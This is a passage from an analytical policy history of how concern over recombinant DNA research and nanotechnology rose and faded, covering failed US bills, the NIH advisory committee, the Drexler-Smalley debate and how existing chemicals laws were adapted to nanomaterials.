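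During the moratorium, an eight-member board of citizens studied the question and recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additions. In February 1977, the council overrode Vellucci and passed an ordinance based on that recommendation, with standards only slightly stricter than NIH's. The board's members had no training in molecular biology, but after several months of study they reached nearly the same conclusion as the RAC. Defenders of local control cited this for years. Many Harvard scientists remained bitter. *Red Tape and DNA*, Chira's 1978 article in the Harvard Crimson, reports that workers in one laboratory believed the delay had let a team in California make a discovery before they could.

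Other places followed. Maryland and New York passed state laws, and Spivak and colleagues list local rules in Berkeley and Emeryville in California, Amherst and Waltham in Massachusetts, and Princeton in New Jersey. In November 1976, two national environmental organisations, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council, petitioned the government to regulate all recombinant DNA work under an existing law on communicable disease. Friends of the Earth sued the following May to stop the research entirely. By then it was hard to call the surge purely elite-driven, since elected councillors, a citizens' board and membership organisations were all involved. But it never became a mass issue. NIH received 170 letters when it asked for comments on its revised guidelines in 1978.

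Many scientists had paid little attention to Washington until early 1977. On 23 February, Fredrickson invited scientific leaders to NIH and had them read passages from the proposed legislation, including the heavy penalties. Two weeks later, a public forum at the National Academy of Sciences turned bitter. Congressional committees held hearings through much of the year. At one, Norton Zinder, a geneticist at Rockefeller University, asked senators to act "with extreme care and without haste" and reminded them how badly churches and states had behaved when they tried to control inquiry.

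### Two bills and no vote

The case for a statute was that the guidelines did not cover private industry, and a federal committee had concluded that no existing law or combination of laws covered all recombinant DNA research. The Toxic Substances Control Act, for instance, exempted chemicals made for scientific experiments. In the spring of 1977, the Environmental Law Reporter wrote that a consensus for legislation had nearly formed and predicted a law "very soon".

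The first of the bills, from Senator Dale Bumpers, would have made researchers liable for any injury regardless of fault. The main one was S. 1217, which Kennedy introduced for President Carter's administration on 1 April 1977. It would have required laboratories to get licences from the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, NIH's parent department, and let the department inspect them. The NIH guidelines would have served as interim regulations. Kennedy then rewrote the bill extensively, and his committee reported it to the full Senate in July. On 26 October, at the request of Majority Leader Robert Byrd, the Senate moved the bill to a section of the calendar for measures it had set aside, and never voted on it.

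That winter, congressional staff met Fredrickson and administration officials to find a simpler approach. Burke Zimmerman, who worked for the House health subcommittee, explains in *The Recombinant DNA Act* that the new bill would last only two years. It would apply NIH's containment rules to everyone, allow fines of $5,000 and set up a commission to study longer-term policy. The department could exempt harmless experiments quickly, without a full rule-making process. Fredrickson personally endorsed the plan. Its sponsors introduced it as H.R. 11192 on 28 February 1978, and two House committees had approved it by late April. In June, Zimmerman told the Crimson that the House would act soon, but the Congress ended without a vote.

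In 1980, Senator Adlai Stevenson III proposed a much weaker bill, under which laboratories outside the guidelines would only have to notify the government of their work. Congress did not act on it either.

### Why no law passed

Most accounts credit new evidence about risk, and some of it did arrive early enough to matter. In June 1977, NIH held a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, where specialists reviewed what was known about K-12 and its behaviour in the body. Fredrickson later conceded that the molecular biologists should have consulted experts on infection much sooner, because these experts understood how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic pathogen. A bacterium needs many separate traits to colonise a gut, cause disease and spread, and K-12 had been living on laboratory dishes for half a century. The estimate of risk fell mainly because different specialists looked at the problem,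 which is a good reason to revise an estimate, and not because of new experimental results.

The most direct test of the feared accident came too late to explain what Congress did. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH planned to put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 and give the bacteria to mice. Mice are very susceptible to polyoma, so the researchers would have a good chance of detecting any infection the bacteria could cause. Opponents went to court in May 1977 to block the study, and the judge did not rule for the government until March 1978. The living bacteria did not infect the mice. Some purified forms of the recombinant DNA did cause infection when injected, though far less readily than the virus itself. When the researchers published these results in *Science* in March 1979, S. 1217 had been dead for well over a year and the first major relaxation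 of the guidelines had taken effect. The results may well have helped to justify the changes of 1980 and 1981.

Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, thought that NIH was relaxing the rules "without any scientific criteria whatsoever" and pointed out that it had no programme to measure the risks. The first charge was unfair to the Falmouth workshop and to a meeting of virologists at Ascot in England in January 1978. Historians have traced some of the 1978 changes to Ascot, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that NIH adopted its recommendations with a few alterations. But King was right about the programme. NIH published a plan for one only in April 1979, after lowering containment. The two sides also disagreed about the burden of proof. The 1978 guidelines proposed that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them, whereas in 1974 the scientists had paused because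 nobody could show that the work was safe.

The best evidence that expert opinion changed is what the people who had raised the alarm did next. By the beginning of 1979, Singer was worried that NIH was relaxing the guidelines too slowly. In 1981 David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties. The RAC refused, and in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. As Wald often said, these scientists had an interest in the outcome, since the rules slowed their work and some of the scientists sat on the boards of new companies. But they had much the same professional interest in 1974, when they asked for the pause.

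Lobbying mattered too, and scientists and universities lobbied both for and against a law. In 1977 many researchers opposed the bills, and Fredrickson says legislators' enthusiasm cooled after scientific societies appealed strongly to Congress. By 1978 Harvard was working hard for a bill, provided it overrode local rules. With two other universities it formed a group, "Friends of DNA", which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. A House committee chairman asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a bill.

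Harvard wanted preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one. After the Cambridge moratorium, universities feared that every city would write its own rules. Environmental groups and Kennedy wanted cities to keep that power. The administration's original S. 1217 let a local rule stand if it was at least as strict as the federal one. The House bill let a local rule stand only if it was stricter and necessary to protect health or the environment. Congressional aides told the Crimson that the Senate would probably not pass a bill without some federal override, which Kennedy opposed, and that he was losing interest in his own bill. Nearly everyone involved accepted the NIH safety standards, so the dispute was mostly about who could add to them.

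Zimmerman plays down both the lobbying and the science. In his account, the 1977 bills contained so much administrative detail that they attracted endless amendments, and they stalled "through sheer inertia". He helped draft the replacement, so he had reason to think a shorter bill would solve the problem. His explanation looked weaker when the shorter bill also failed, with preemption still in dispute.

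Voluntary compliance by industry probably explains why Congress did not try harder to pass a law after 1978. Johnson reports that most companies had decided to follow the guidelines, and firms such as Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted plans for large-scale production to the RAC although no law required it. In December 1978 Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, also asked regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use their existing powers over private research. Spivak and colleagues suggest that the promise of the technology may have outweighed the concerns, and cite the production of human insulin in bacteria, which Genentech announced in September 1978, nearly a year after the Senate had set S. 1217 aside.

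The dispute over preempting local rules seems to best explain why bills that had cleared their committees did not become law in 1977 and 1978. Falling estimates of risk explain why so few people minded and why the issue did not return. If the danger had looked as serious in 1979 as it did in 1974, Congress would have had a strong reason to settle the dispute. The label "estimated risk falls" therefore describes the decline in attention better than it describes the failure of the bills.

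### What Asilomar left out

Asilomar's critics object more to the questions it left out than to its conclusions. The historian Susan Wright and others have argued that the organisers reduced a broad issue to laboratory safety, on which molecular biologists could claim expertise. The conference did not try to settle whether people should alter human genes, whether armies might use the technique, or who should own and profit from it. Outside the conference, people raised these subjects constantly. The Environmental Law Reporter's 1977 article devotes a section to patents and considers the effects of altering plant and animal species.

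Some people also complained about who was making the decisions. At NIH's public hearing on the draft guidelines, Roy Curtiss, who had worked on weakened strains of *E. coli*, warned that the scientists writing the rules might appear to have a vested interest in them. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes Wright's three groups of dissenters from the draft: people who thought the experiments were spreading before anyone understood the risk, people who worried about research the government did not fund, and people who wanted more public representation. NIH still issued guidelines along the lines the scientists had recommended.

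Walters admits that the invitation list was narrow and the meeting semi-private, but considers these minor points. He has a point, since 150 scientists could agree in a few days on which experiments needed a P3 laboratory but were unlikely to agree on the ethics of altering human beings. A narrow question also suited NIH, which had authority over laboratories but very little over patents or weapons. The subjects left out still came before the RAC later. In June 1982 it considered biological weapons and decided not to add a ban to the guidelines, reasoning that the 1972 treaty on such weapons already covered them. Soon afterwards it took up human gene therapy, which gave it a new role.

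### The advisory committee's second career

By 1982 the RAC had little left to do. Laboratory work had proved generally safe, and local committees had taken over most of the remaining oversight. That November, a presidential commission on bioethics published *Splicing Life*, a report on human genetic engineering. The report suggested that a revised RAC might review attempts to transfer genes into patients. According to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, the RAC discussed the idea in 1983, and a working group recommended that it accept the job.

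The need for some oversight was already clear. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients with an inherited blood disorder, one in Israel and one in Italy, without authorisation. An NIH inquiry found that he had broken both the guidelines and the federal rules on human subjects. NIH penalised him through his existing grants and restricted his access to new ones for three years. The case is probably the clearest evidence that a funding condition can be enforced effectively, at least against someone who depends on the funder.

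The working group, which Walters chaired, wrote questions for researchers who wanted to try gene transfer, and the RAC began to review their plans case by case. The first authorised experiment took place at NIH in 1990. The FDA also had to approve such trials, but it reviewed them in private, while the RAC met in public. As the FDA's expertise grew, the RAC's separate approval seemed increasingly redundant.

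In 1996 Harold Varmus, then director of NIH, tried to abolish the committee. After scientific societies and others objected, NIH (1996) proposed to keep it but cut it from 25 members to 15. It would still discuss novel experiments but lose the power to approve individual ones. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, a relatively healthy volunteer, died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, and support for public review grew for a time. NIH (2019) later removed the requirement to register trial plans with the committee, saying this duplicated reports researchers already made to other bodies. NIH also renamed the committee and gave it a general brief to advise on emerging biotechnology.

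The committee outlived the controversy by more than forty years, as Downs would have predicted. It survived by taking on a subject that Asilomar had avoided, then lost its powers one at a time as a regulator with statutory authority took over.

### What remains in 2026

The guidelines have lasted better than the committee that wrote them. NIH has kept adding to them as the science has changed, and their title now also covers synthetic DNA and RNA. In April 2024, NIH (2024) published containment requirements that had no equivalent in 1976. They apply to organisms with gene drives, which are genetic elements that spread through a population because offspring inherit them more often than chance would predict.

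Institutional biosafety committees, which grew out of the 1976 requirements, do most of the daily work of applying the guidelines. Each institution covered by the guidelines must have one. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* notes that each committee must have at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution who represent the local community. Most committees also review other dangerous biological research, such as work with deadly pathogens, although NIH has not required this.

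The committees' meetings are usually routine. VA Greater Los Angeles Healthcare System's *IBC Minutes* (2026) record a 24-minute meeting on 11 February 2026, attended by nine voting members, including two community representatives. They discussed how long an approval should last, which the guidelines leave to each committee, and settled on three years for most projects. The minutes are public because NIH began requiring institutions to post them for meetings from June 2025 onwards, as the University of Maine explained to its researchers in *Biosafety* (2025). The people who staff and advise these committees now have a professional association, ABSA International (2026), which surveyed its members before sending NIH recommendations on the next set of rules.

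Local rules have also lasted. Cambridge extended its ordinance to companies in the early 1980s and still required permits for recombinant DNA laboratories in the 2020s. By then the city had one of the largest concentrations of biotechnology firms in the world, so the ordinance evidently did not drive the industry away.

The 1976 framework is now undergoing its largest revision. NIH (2025) announced the project in September 2025, and NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued on 19 August 2026, contains a draft policy that would replace the guidelines entirely. The public can comment until 19 October. NIH (2026) planned to publish the final version in autumn 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after publication. The existing guidelines apply until then.

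The biggest change is that an experiment would come under the rules because of its hazard rather than its technique. The 1976 guidelines required review of experiments that joined DNA in a test tube, even if the result was harmless, but did not cover work with a naturally occurring deadly virus. The new policy would cover research with any biohazard that poses a known or potential risk to human health, including unmodified pathogens, toxins and prions, and would drop genetically modified plants. In effect, NIH would give up the assumption it adopted half a century ago that recombinant DNA is a special category of danger.

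A comparison that NIH (2026) prepared shows how much of the old machinery would stay:

| | Current guidelines | Draft policy of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Condition of NIH funding | Condition of NIH funding |
| Local review | Biosafety committee registered with NIH, with yearly updates | Biosafety committee, with an institutional assurance that NIH approves every four years |
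| Low-risk experiments | The committee cannot delegate its review | One member or a few members may approve some classes |
| Lowering containment | NIH must approve | Committee decides for moderate-risk agents; NIH approves first requests for the most dangerous ones |
| Accidents | Significant incidents go to NIH, and the public can request the reports | The more serious incidents go to NIH, and institutions post all reports online |
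| Gene transfer into patients | Committee approves every trial | Committee approves only certain kinds, such as products that can replicate or integrate |

Peters and Hogwood would count this as a succession. The name and the original subject would disappear, while graded containment, local committees and enforcement through grants would continue.

The draft would also leave open the gap that S. 1217 was supposed to close. It applies to all relevant research at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever pays for the project, but it would not bind a company that receives none. NIH is asking for ideas on how to encourage such companies to comply voluntarily. The White House faced the same limit in July 2026, when it issued a separate policy banning federal funding for the most dangerous experiments that could make pathogens more harmful (Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function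 Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, 2026). Jones Day (2026) quotes the policy's statement that stopping such work at every American organisation would take "additional statutory action".

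## Nanotechnology: from feared machines to ordinary chemical regulation

Grant conditions could control most recombinant DNA work in the 1970s because the government paid for most of it. They would not have covered much of nanotechnology, because companies were already selling products that contained engineered particles when campaigners first asked for rules. Concern about nanotechnology rose quickly after 2000 and had largely faded by the mid-2010s. No government declared the moratorium that some campaigners wanted. Regulators instead adapted existing chemicals laws, slowly and with long arguments about definitions.

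The name "nanotechnology" covered two quite different dangers, and concern about only one of them ended because the feared technology never arrived.

### Self-replicating machines and very small particles

Nanotechnology now usually means engineering matter at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres, or billionths of a metre. A human hair is roughly 80,000 nanometres thick. The engineer K. Eric Drexler, who popularised the word in the 1980s, used it more narrowly. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* he imagined "assemblers", machines that would build objects by guiding molecules into exact positions. An assembler that could build almost anything could presumably copy itself.

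Drexler gave the example of a machine that takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself. If the copies also copied themselves at that rate, one machine would become about 69 billion after 36 doublings, which would take ten hours. Real machines would eventually run short of energy or raw materials, as bacteria do, but Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" might destroy the living world before anyone could stop them. People in the field called this the "grey goo" problem.

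Bill Joy brought the idea to a much larger audience with his essay in Wired (2000). He had read Drexler's book in the 1980s, but physicists then persuaded him that the technology might not work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999, another physicist told him that electronic components made from individual molecules had become practical. Joy decided that the breakthrough needed for assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years". The evidence did little to support this prediction, because molecular electronic components cannot build things or copy themselves.

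The other danger came from existing materials. Manufacturers were already using very fine titanium dioxide in sunscreens and silver particles to kill bacteria, and they were scaling up production of carbon nanotubes, which are rolled sheets of carbon atoms a few nanometres wide. Toxicologists worried about workers inhaling such particles and about what the particles might do in the body or in rivers. Nanoparticles do not multiply, so the harm they can do depends on how much of them people are exposed to, as with lead or asbestos. Chemicals regulation exists to deal with that kind of harm.

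### Why size can change a material's behaviour

A familiar chemical can behave differently as a very fine powder, mainly because the powder has so much more surface.

A solid cube measuring 1 centimetre along each edge has a surface area of 6 square centimetres. Cutting it into cubes measuring 10 nanometres along each edge produces 10^18 of them, because a million fit along each edge of the original. Each small cube has a surface area of 600 square nanometres. Together they contain the same amount of material as the original, but their total surface area is a million times larger, at 600 square metres, or more than two tennis courts.

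A cube with edges of length *L* has a surface area of 6*L*² and a volume of *L*³, so its surface area per unit of volume is 6/*L*, the same as for a sphere of diameter *L*. Halving the size of the particles therefore doubles the surface area of each gram. In particles 100 nanometres across, the usual upper limit for nanotechnology, a cubic centimetre of material has 60 square metres of surface.

The proportion of atoms at the surface also rises. If atoms are about 0.25 nanometres apart, a 10-nanometre cube is 40 atoms wide and contains 64,000 atoms. The interior is 38 atoms wide and contains 54,872, which leaves 9,128, or 14%, at the surface. In the original cube, about one atom in seven million is at the surface. Surface atoms have fewer neighbours to bond with and tend to react more readily, so a gram of fine powder may dissolve faster or irritate the lungs more than a gram of coarse powder.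 In the smallest particles, quantum effects can also change properties such as colour.

Particle size matters for regulation because safety limits usually refer to mass. In 2011 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommended that workers breathe no more than 2.4 milligrams of fine titanium dioxide per cubic metre of air. For the ultrafine form of the same chemical, which includes nanoparticles, it recommended a limit of 0.3 milligrams, one-eighth as much.

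The calculation does not show that nanoparticles in general are dangerous. Some materials are fairly harmless at any size, and small particles often clump together, which hides part of their surface. Shape can matter more. In 2008, researchers at the University of Edinburgh and elsewhere injected carbon nanotubes into the abdominal cavities of mice. Long nanotubes caused inflammation like that caused by asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not. The surface argument is a good reason to test a nanoscale material separately from the bulk chemical, but it is not enough to predict the result.

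### The moratorium call and the memory of genetically modified food

The US government was promoting nanotechnology before most people had heard of any danger. In January 2000, President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates research funding across federal agencies. Joy's essay appeared about three months later. In November 2002, Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a thriller about swarms of tiny machines. Times Higher Education's *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* treats Joy, Crichton and ETC Group campaigners as attacking the field on several fronts, although the campaigners were mainly worried about toxic particles.

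The ETC Group (2002) first called for a moratorium that July. It wanted the heads of state due to meet at a United Nations summit in Johannesburg to halt commercial production of new nanomaterials while governments set up a worldwide process to evaluate them. It repeated the demand in an 80-page report in January 2003, which attracted more attention. Semiconductor Digest (2003), a trade publication, noted that the report proposed two separate measures, a moratorium on new commercial materials and a shutdown of all research on molecular manufacturing (Drexler's later name for building with assemblers). A hostile column, Reason's *The Smaller the Better*, quotes the group's view that such work "must not proceed—even in the laboratory" without broad public understanding. In April the group published another paper, announced in ETC Group's *Size Matters!* (2003), arguing for a mandatory moratorium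 on synthetic nanoparticles that nobody had tested for safety.

By Kingdon's standard, neither proposal was ready for a government to adopt. In 2003 there was no agreed legal definition of a nanomaterial and no list of those on sale, so an official who wanted to stop production of "new nanomaterials" could not have said which factories had to close. But the group had found a real gap in the law. In the press release for its January report, *The Big Down* (2003), ETC Group pointed out that many of the products were smaller versions of conventional compounds, so regulators saw no need to examine them again. The group also forecast in the release that by 2005 the technology would attract "more interest and controversy than biotech", but this did not happen.

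At the time, however, the forecast seemed plausible. European consumers had turned against genetically modified (GM) food in the late 1990s. Scientific American's *Nanotech* reports that Britain had a three-year moratorium on growing GM crops commercially, and that the ETC Group had lobbied heavily against Monsanto, the best-known company selling them. Many supporters of nanotechnology feared it would face the same backlash.

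*Settling into the midstream* (Bosso, 2016) reviewed nearly 90 scholarly papers on nanotechnology governance from 2003 to 2013. Bosso found that the early ones repeatedly referred to GM food, usually as a story about an ill-informed public that had rejected a promising technology. On that view, the solution was to educate people before they made up their minds.

In *From Bio to Nano*, Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues drew a different lesson from interviews with people who had helped to regulate GM crops in Britain. The government's scientific advisory committee assessed the direct risks of each crop separately. Its former chairman explained that a single insect-resistant variety would have little effect on insects and birds, because it would cover only a small part of the country. If every farmer grew such crops, the effect would be enormous, but no one was responsible for adding up the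 separate effects. The committee also had no way to consider whether people wanted a few corporations to control the food supply, so opponents argued about safety when they were often worried about something else. Kearnes and colleagues doubt that GM crops and nanotechnology are similar enough for a direct comparison. But if they are right about GM crops, explaining the science better would not have prevented the conflict.

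### A research law and an expert report

The main political response in the United States was a law to fund research, the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which President George W. Bush signed in December 2003. It authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies and gave no agency any new power over products. Congress did include worries about the technology among the subjects of research. Bosso notes that the act set aside fairly large sums for studying public attitudes and for science education, and he connects this with the fear of another GM controversy. The act also ordered the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study whether molecular self-assembly was a feasible way to manufacture things and how to develop self-replicating machines responsibly.

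In 2003 David Sainsbury, Britain's science minister, commissioned a report on nanotechnology from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. A member of their working group wrote in Physics World that hardly a week passed at the time without a scare story or an announcement of a lucrative breakthrough. The academies published their report on 29 July 2004. The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), which summarises the report, describes nanoparticles as "one small area of nanotechnologies" but calls for immediate research into their effects on health and the environment.

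The academies considered self-replicating machines too remote for regulators to worry about. They wanted regulators to treat a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance, even if companies had sold the ordinary form for decades. They also wanted an independent scientific committee to approve nanoparticle ingredients before companies put them in consumer products such as cosmetics, and a publicly funded centre to study toxicity. Officials could have carried out any of these proposals by changing existing rules or budgets, which was not true of the ETC Group's demands.

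The British government accepted much of the report's analysis but declined to pay for the centre. In 2007 the government's Council for Science and Technology criticised it for spending only about £600,000 a year on the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials. Five years after publication, the Responsible Nano Forum asked scientists, investors, unions and campaigners what the report had achieved. It published 28 replies under the title "A beacon or just a landmark?", as given in the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *5 years on*.

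### A debate that most people never heard

Nearly everyone involved was a scientist, an official, a company or a professional campaigner. The ETC Group presented its report at the World Social Forum in Brazil, which attracted over 100,000 activists, and planned a conference in Brussels with European Greens and Greenpeace, but it did not build a mass campaign. The Environmental Defense Fund, which had petitioned for federal regulation of recombinant DNA in 1976, later worked with the chemical company DuPont on a voluntary procedure for assessing nanomaterials. The heads of the two organisations announced their approach in a 2005 article headlined "Let's Get Nanotech Right", which Bosso cites.

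Surveys suggest that the public was barely aware of any of this. In a British survey for the academies' report, 29% of respondents had heard of nanotechnology and 19% could offer some definition of it. Four years later, when the National Nanotechnology Initiative was in its eighth year, Peter D. Hart Research Associates surveyed Americans for the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a Washington research group that studied the technology's risks. In that survey, 49% had heard nothing at all about nanotechnology and 7% had heard a lot.

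A few local governments got involved. In December 2006, Berkeley, California, began requiring companies and laboratories to report the manufactured nanoparticles they handled. Cambridge, Massachusetts, which had passed a recombinant DNA ordinance 30 years earlier, considered a similar rule. In 2008 its public health department recommended against a new ordinance and suggested a voluntary inventory instead. There was no campaign like Mayor Vellucci's against recombinant DNA research, and few if any other cities followed Berkeley.

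"Elite-driven" therefore fits nanotechnology better than it fits recombinant DNA. Public boredom, which is central to Downs's explanation, can hardly have ended the surge, because most people had never been very interested in nanotechnology.

### Drexler and Smalley

The fear of grey goo assumed that someone could build an assembler. The most prominent scientist to dispute this was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for the discovery of fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. In 2001 he published two objections. An assembler's "fingers" would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat for enough of them to fit around a chemical reaction. They would also be too sticky, because the atom they were moving would bond to them.

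*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters between the two men. Drexler began by accusing Smalley of attacking a machine that nobody had proposed. He said his assemblers would hold reactive molecules in the right position and let them react, rather than pick up single atoms. He compared them to enzymes and ribosomes, which build molecules in living cells.

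Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so a machine that used them could not make anything unstable in water. He said it also could not make silicon crystals or metals such as steel and copper, on which modern technology depends. A machine that worked without water, he argued, would need an area of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to explain it.

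Drexler answered that he was describing something more like a factory than a cell. Computers would control it, conveyors would carry the parts, and mechanical devices would position the molecules so precisely that most unwanted reactions could not occur. Smalley did not think that positioning was enough. He wrote that if a robot arm pushes two molecules together, they will react, but usually not in the way one wants. To guide the reaction, the arm would need something very like an enzyme at its tip, which brought back the problem of water. He suspected that very few reactions would work reliably.

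The New Atlantis argued that the exchange had not settled the matter, and that Smalley had in the end abandoned scientific reasoning and accused Drexler of having "scared our children". Smalley showed that Drexler could not point to a demonstrated set of reactions for building an assembler. This did not prove that assemblers were impossible, but it was a fairly good reason for officials to worry about something else first. The National Research Council took a similar position in 2006, in a study ordered by Congress. It said that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing would achieve, and it recommended experiments.

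Both men also had reasons to care about how the public saw the field. Baum reports that Smalley believed talk of dangers was threatening support for nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, went further and claimed that Smalley dismissed Joy's concerns because he feared for government funding. Drexler thought the dangers made it more important for the United States and its allies to do the research. He did not ask for a pause, and he compared a failure to develop the technology to "unilateral disarmament".

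By then Drexler had also moved away from the machines that frightened Joy. He told Smalley that his factories would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued in a journal article that molecular manufacturing would not need free-living replicators, and that deliberate misuse was a more serious concern than an accident.

The 20 years in Joy's forecast ended in 2020, and nobody has built an assembler of the kind he feared. Officials had more or less stopped discussing grey goo by about 2006, so the missed forecast cannot have ended the concern. They had already decided that the machines were remote. This decision would be easy to reverse, since neither Smalley nor the National Research Council showed that a working replicator would be safe.

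### No disaster and no single industry

The particles did arrive, so their disappearance from political debate needs another explanation.

One reason is that the public never recognised any event as a nanotechnology disaster. The closest Europe came was a false alarm in March 2006, when around 100 people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called "Magic Nano". The manufacturer recalled it, and the ETC Group repeated its call for a moratorium. The German authorities then found that the spray contained no nanoparticles. A more serious report came from China in 2009, when doctors described seven women with severe lung damage who had worked with a plastic coating in a badly ventilated room. Two of them died. The doctors found nanoparticles in the women's lungs, but other specialists doubted whether the particles were responsible, since the women had also breathed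 fumes from the heated plastic.

The absence of a known disaster is only weak evidence of safety. Asbestos can take decades to cause cancer, and hardly anyone was tracking which workers had handled which nanomaterials. But Goss and Lacombe's study of gun control suggests that attention lasts when real events keep renewing it, and nanotechnology had no such events.

Nanotechnology also split into separate policy issues, depending on the product. Bosso predicted in 2016 that "we won't be talking about nano that much longer", because nanotechnology is a way of making other things. A silver coating that kills bacteria is legally a pesticide in the United States, so it will interest groups that campaign about pesticides. A particle that carries medicine into the brain is a drug, so it concerns the FDA and patients' groups. Bosso did not expect any advocacy group to work only on nanotechnology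 once its products were on the market. Pfizer's and Moderna's COVID-19 vaccines, for example, deliver their genetic material in fatty nanoparticles, and medicines agencies reviewed them as vaccines.

The subject of nanotechnology broke up into many smaller ones, and each went to an agency that already dealt with similar products. This does not quite fit any of the three endings set out earlier. Experts did not conclude that nanoparticles were safe. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified one type of carbon nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans. Opponents did not defeat a major bill on nanotechnology, because Congress never seriously considered one.

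### Old laws and their critics

Regulators decided that they mostly did not need new laws. In 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that, under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, it would treat a nanoscale chemical as new only if it had a new molecular structure. Carbon nanotubes usually counted as new, so a company had to notify the agency before making them. Nanoscale titanium dioxide did not, because it has the same chemical formula as the ordinary pigment. The British academies had advised against making this distinction.

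The 1976 law was also weak. Bosso explains that Congress had exempted some 62,000 existing chemicals from systematic testing to get the law passed. Companies could keep a great deal of information secret by calling it confidential, and the EPA had not tried to use the law to remove a substance from the market since 1991, when a court blocked most of its ban on asbestos. In December 2011 the EPA's inspector general found that the agency had enough legal authority over nanomaterials but lacked the information and procedures to manage their risks.

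Hansen, Maynard and colleagues (2008) criticized the authorities more broadly in *Late lessons from early warnings for nanotechnology*, which examined whether governments were applying 12 lessons that the European Environment Agency had drawn from earlier failures, such as those involving persistent toxic chemicals and gases that damage the ozone layer. They thought that nanotechnology had made a good start, but that many of the bodies promoting it were also responsible for regulating it, that research on risk was not clearly answering the most important safety questions, and that the public had too little say.

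The charge of a conflict of interest needs some qualification in the American case. Most of the research money went to agencies that do not regulate products, such as the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense. But the EPA and the FDA belonged to the same initiative, and its coordinating office also spoke for the government about safety. When the journalist Andrew Schneider published a series of alarming articles in 2010, the office replied that the risk identified so far was "essentially theoretical" and should be weighed against economic growth and jobs.

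The spending figures support the critics better. According to Bosso, the office told Schneider that federal spending on health, safety and environmental research had tripled, from $34.8 million in the 2005 fiscal year to $91.6 million in 2010. It had actually grown 2.6-fold, and was only about 5% of the $1.7 billion the government spent on nanotechnology in 2010. Even the 2005 figure may have been too high. Andrew Maynard reviewed the individual projects and estimated in 2006 that about $11 million a year was going to research that was highly relevant to risk. Much of the rest paid for work on subjects such as medical uses that might have some bearing on safety.

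The right share is hard to determine. Producing a material is often quicker than testing it, and in 2005 researchers lacked reliable ways to measure nanoparticles in air or water, so they could not have spent a much larger budget well immediately. Still, the government's planning was weak. A National Research Council review completed in December 2008 found that its plan for safety research lacked basic elements of a strategy, such as clear goals and an agency accountable for reaching them.

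### What remains, and what companies must do

Nanotechnology left behind many programmes and documents but only a few that oblige companies to do anything:

| Legacy | Status | Duty on companies |
|---|---|---|
| US safety research | Part of a broader "responsible development" category since 2021 | None |
| US social-science centres | Dedicated funding ended around 2016 | None |
| EPA voluntary reporting programme | Ran from 2008 to 2009 | None |
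| EPA reporting rule | In effect since August 2017 | Report existing information once for each material |
| OECD and ISO test methods | In use, with new ones still appearing | None directly, but regulators accept or require them |
| EU rules on cosmetics | Applied since July 2013 | Label nano ingredients and notify the authorities before sale |
| EU chemical registration rules | Applied since January 2020 | Describe each nanoscale form and provide safety data on it |

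Worry about another GM controversy led the National Science Foundation to fund two social-science centres from 2005, the Centers for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. It later joined the EPA in funding two environmental research centres, led by Duke University and the University of California, Los Angeles. Bosso thinks the most durable result is a loose network of researchers, independent of industry and government, who now train students. He had received some of this funding himself, so he is not a neutral judge. But the network does exist, and some of its members, including Maynard, have since written about what AI regulators might learn from nanotechnology.

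A law that requires safety data is of little use if laboratories lack test methods that produce data regulators trust. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set up a committee on nanotechnologies in 2005. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, started a working party in 2006 and organised tests of about a dozen common nanomaterials. In 2013 the OECD advised governments to regulate nanomaterials through their existing chemicals laws, with adaptations where necessary. Its formal test guidelines came later, including one on how well particles stay dispersed in water (2017), one on measuring particle size (2022), and one on surface area in 2023, about two decades after carbon nanotubes came on the market.

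The EPA's voluntary programme failed by almost any standard. About 30 companies sent in basic information, and four agreed to do more detailed work. The agency's interim report estimated that companies had not reported about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale. Bosso says the programme strengthened critics' arguments for changing the law. Genentech and other firms had volunteered their recombinant DNA plans to reassure the public about a technology that was constantly in the news. Nanomaterial companies had little to gain from volunteering because few people were paying attention to their technology.

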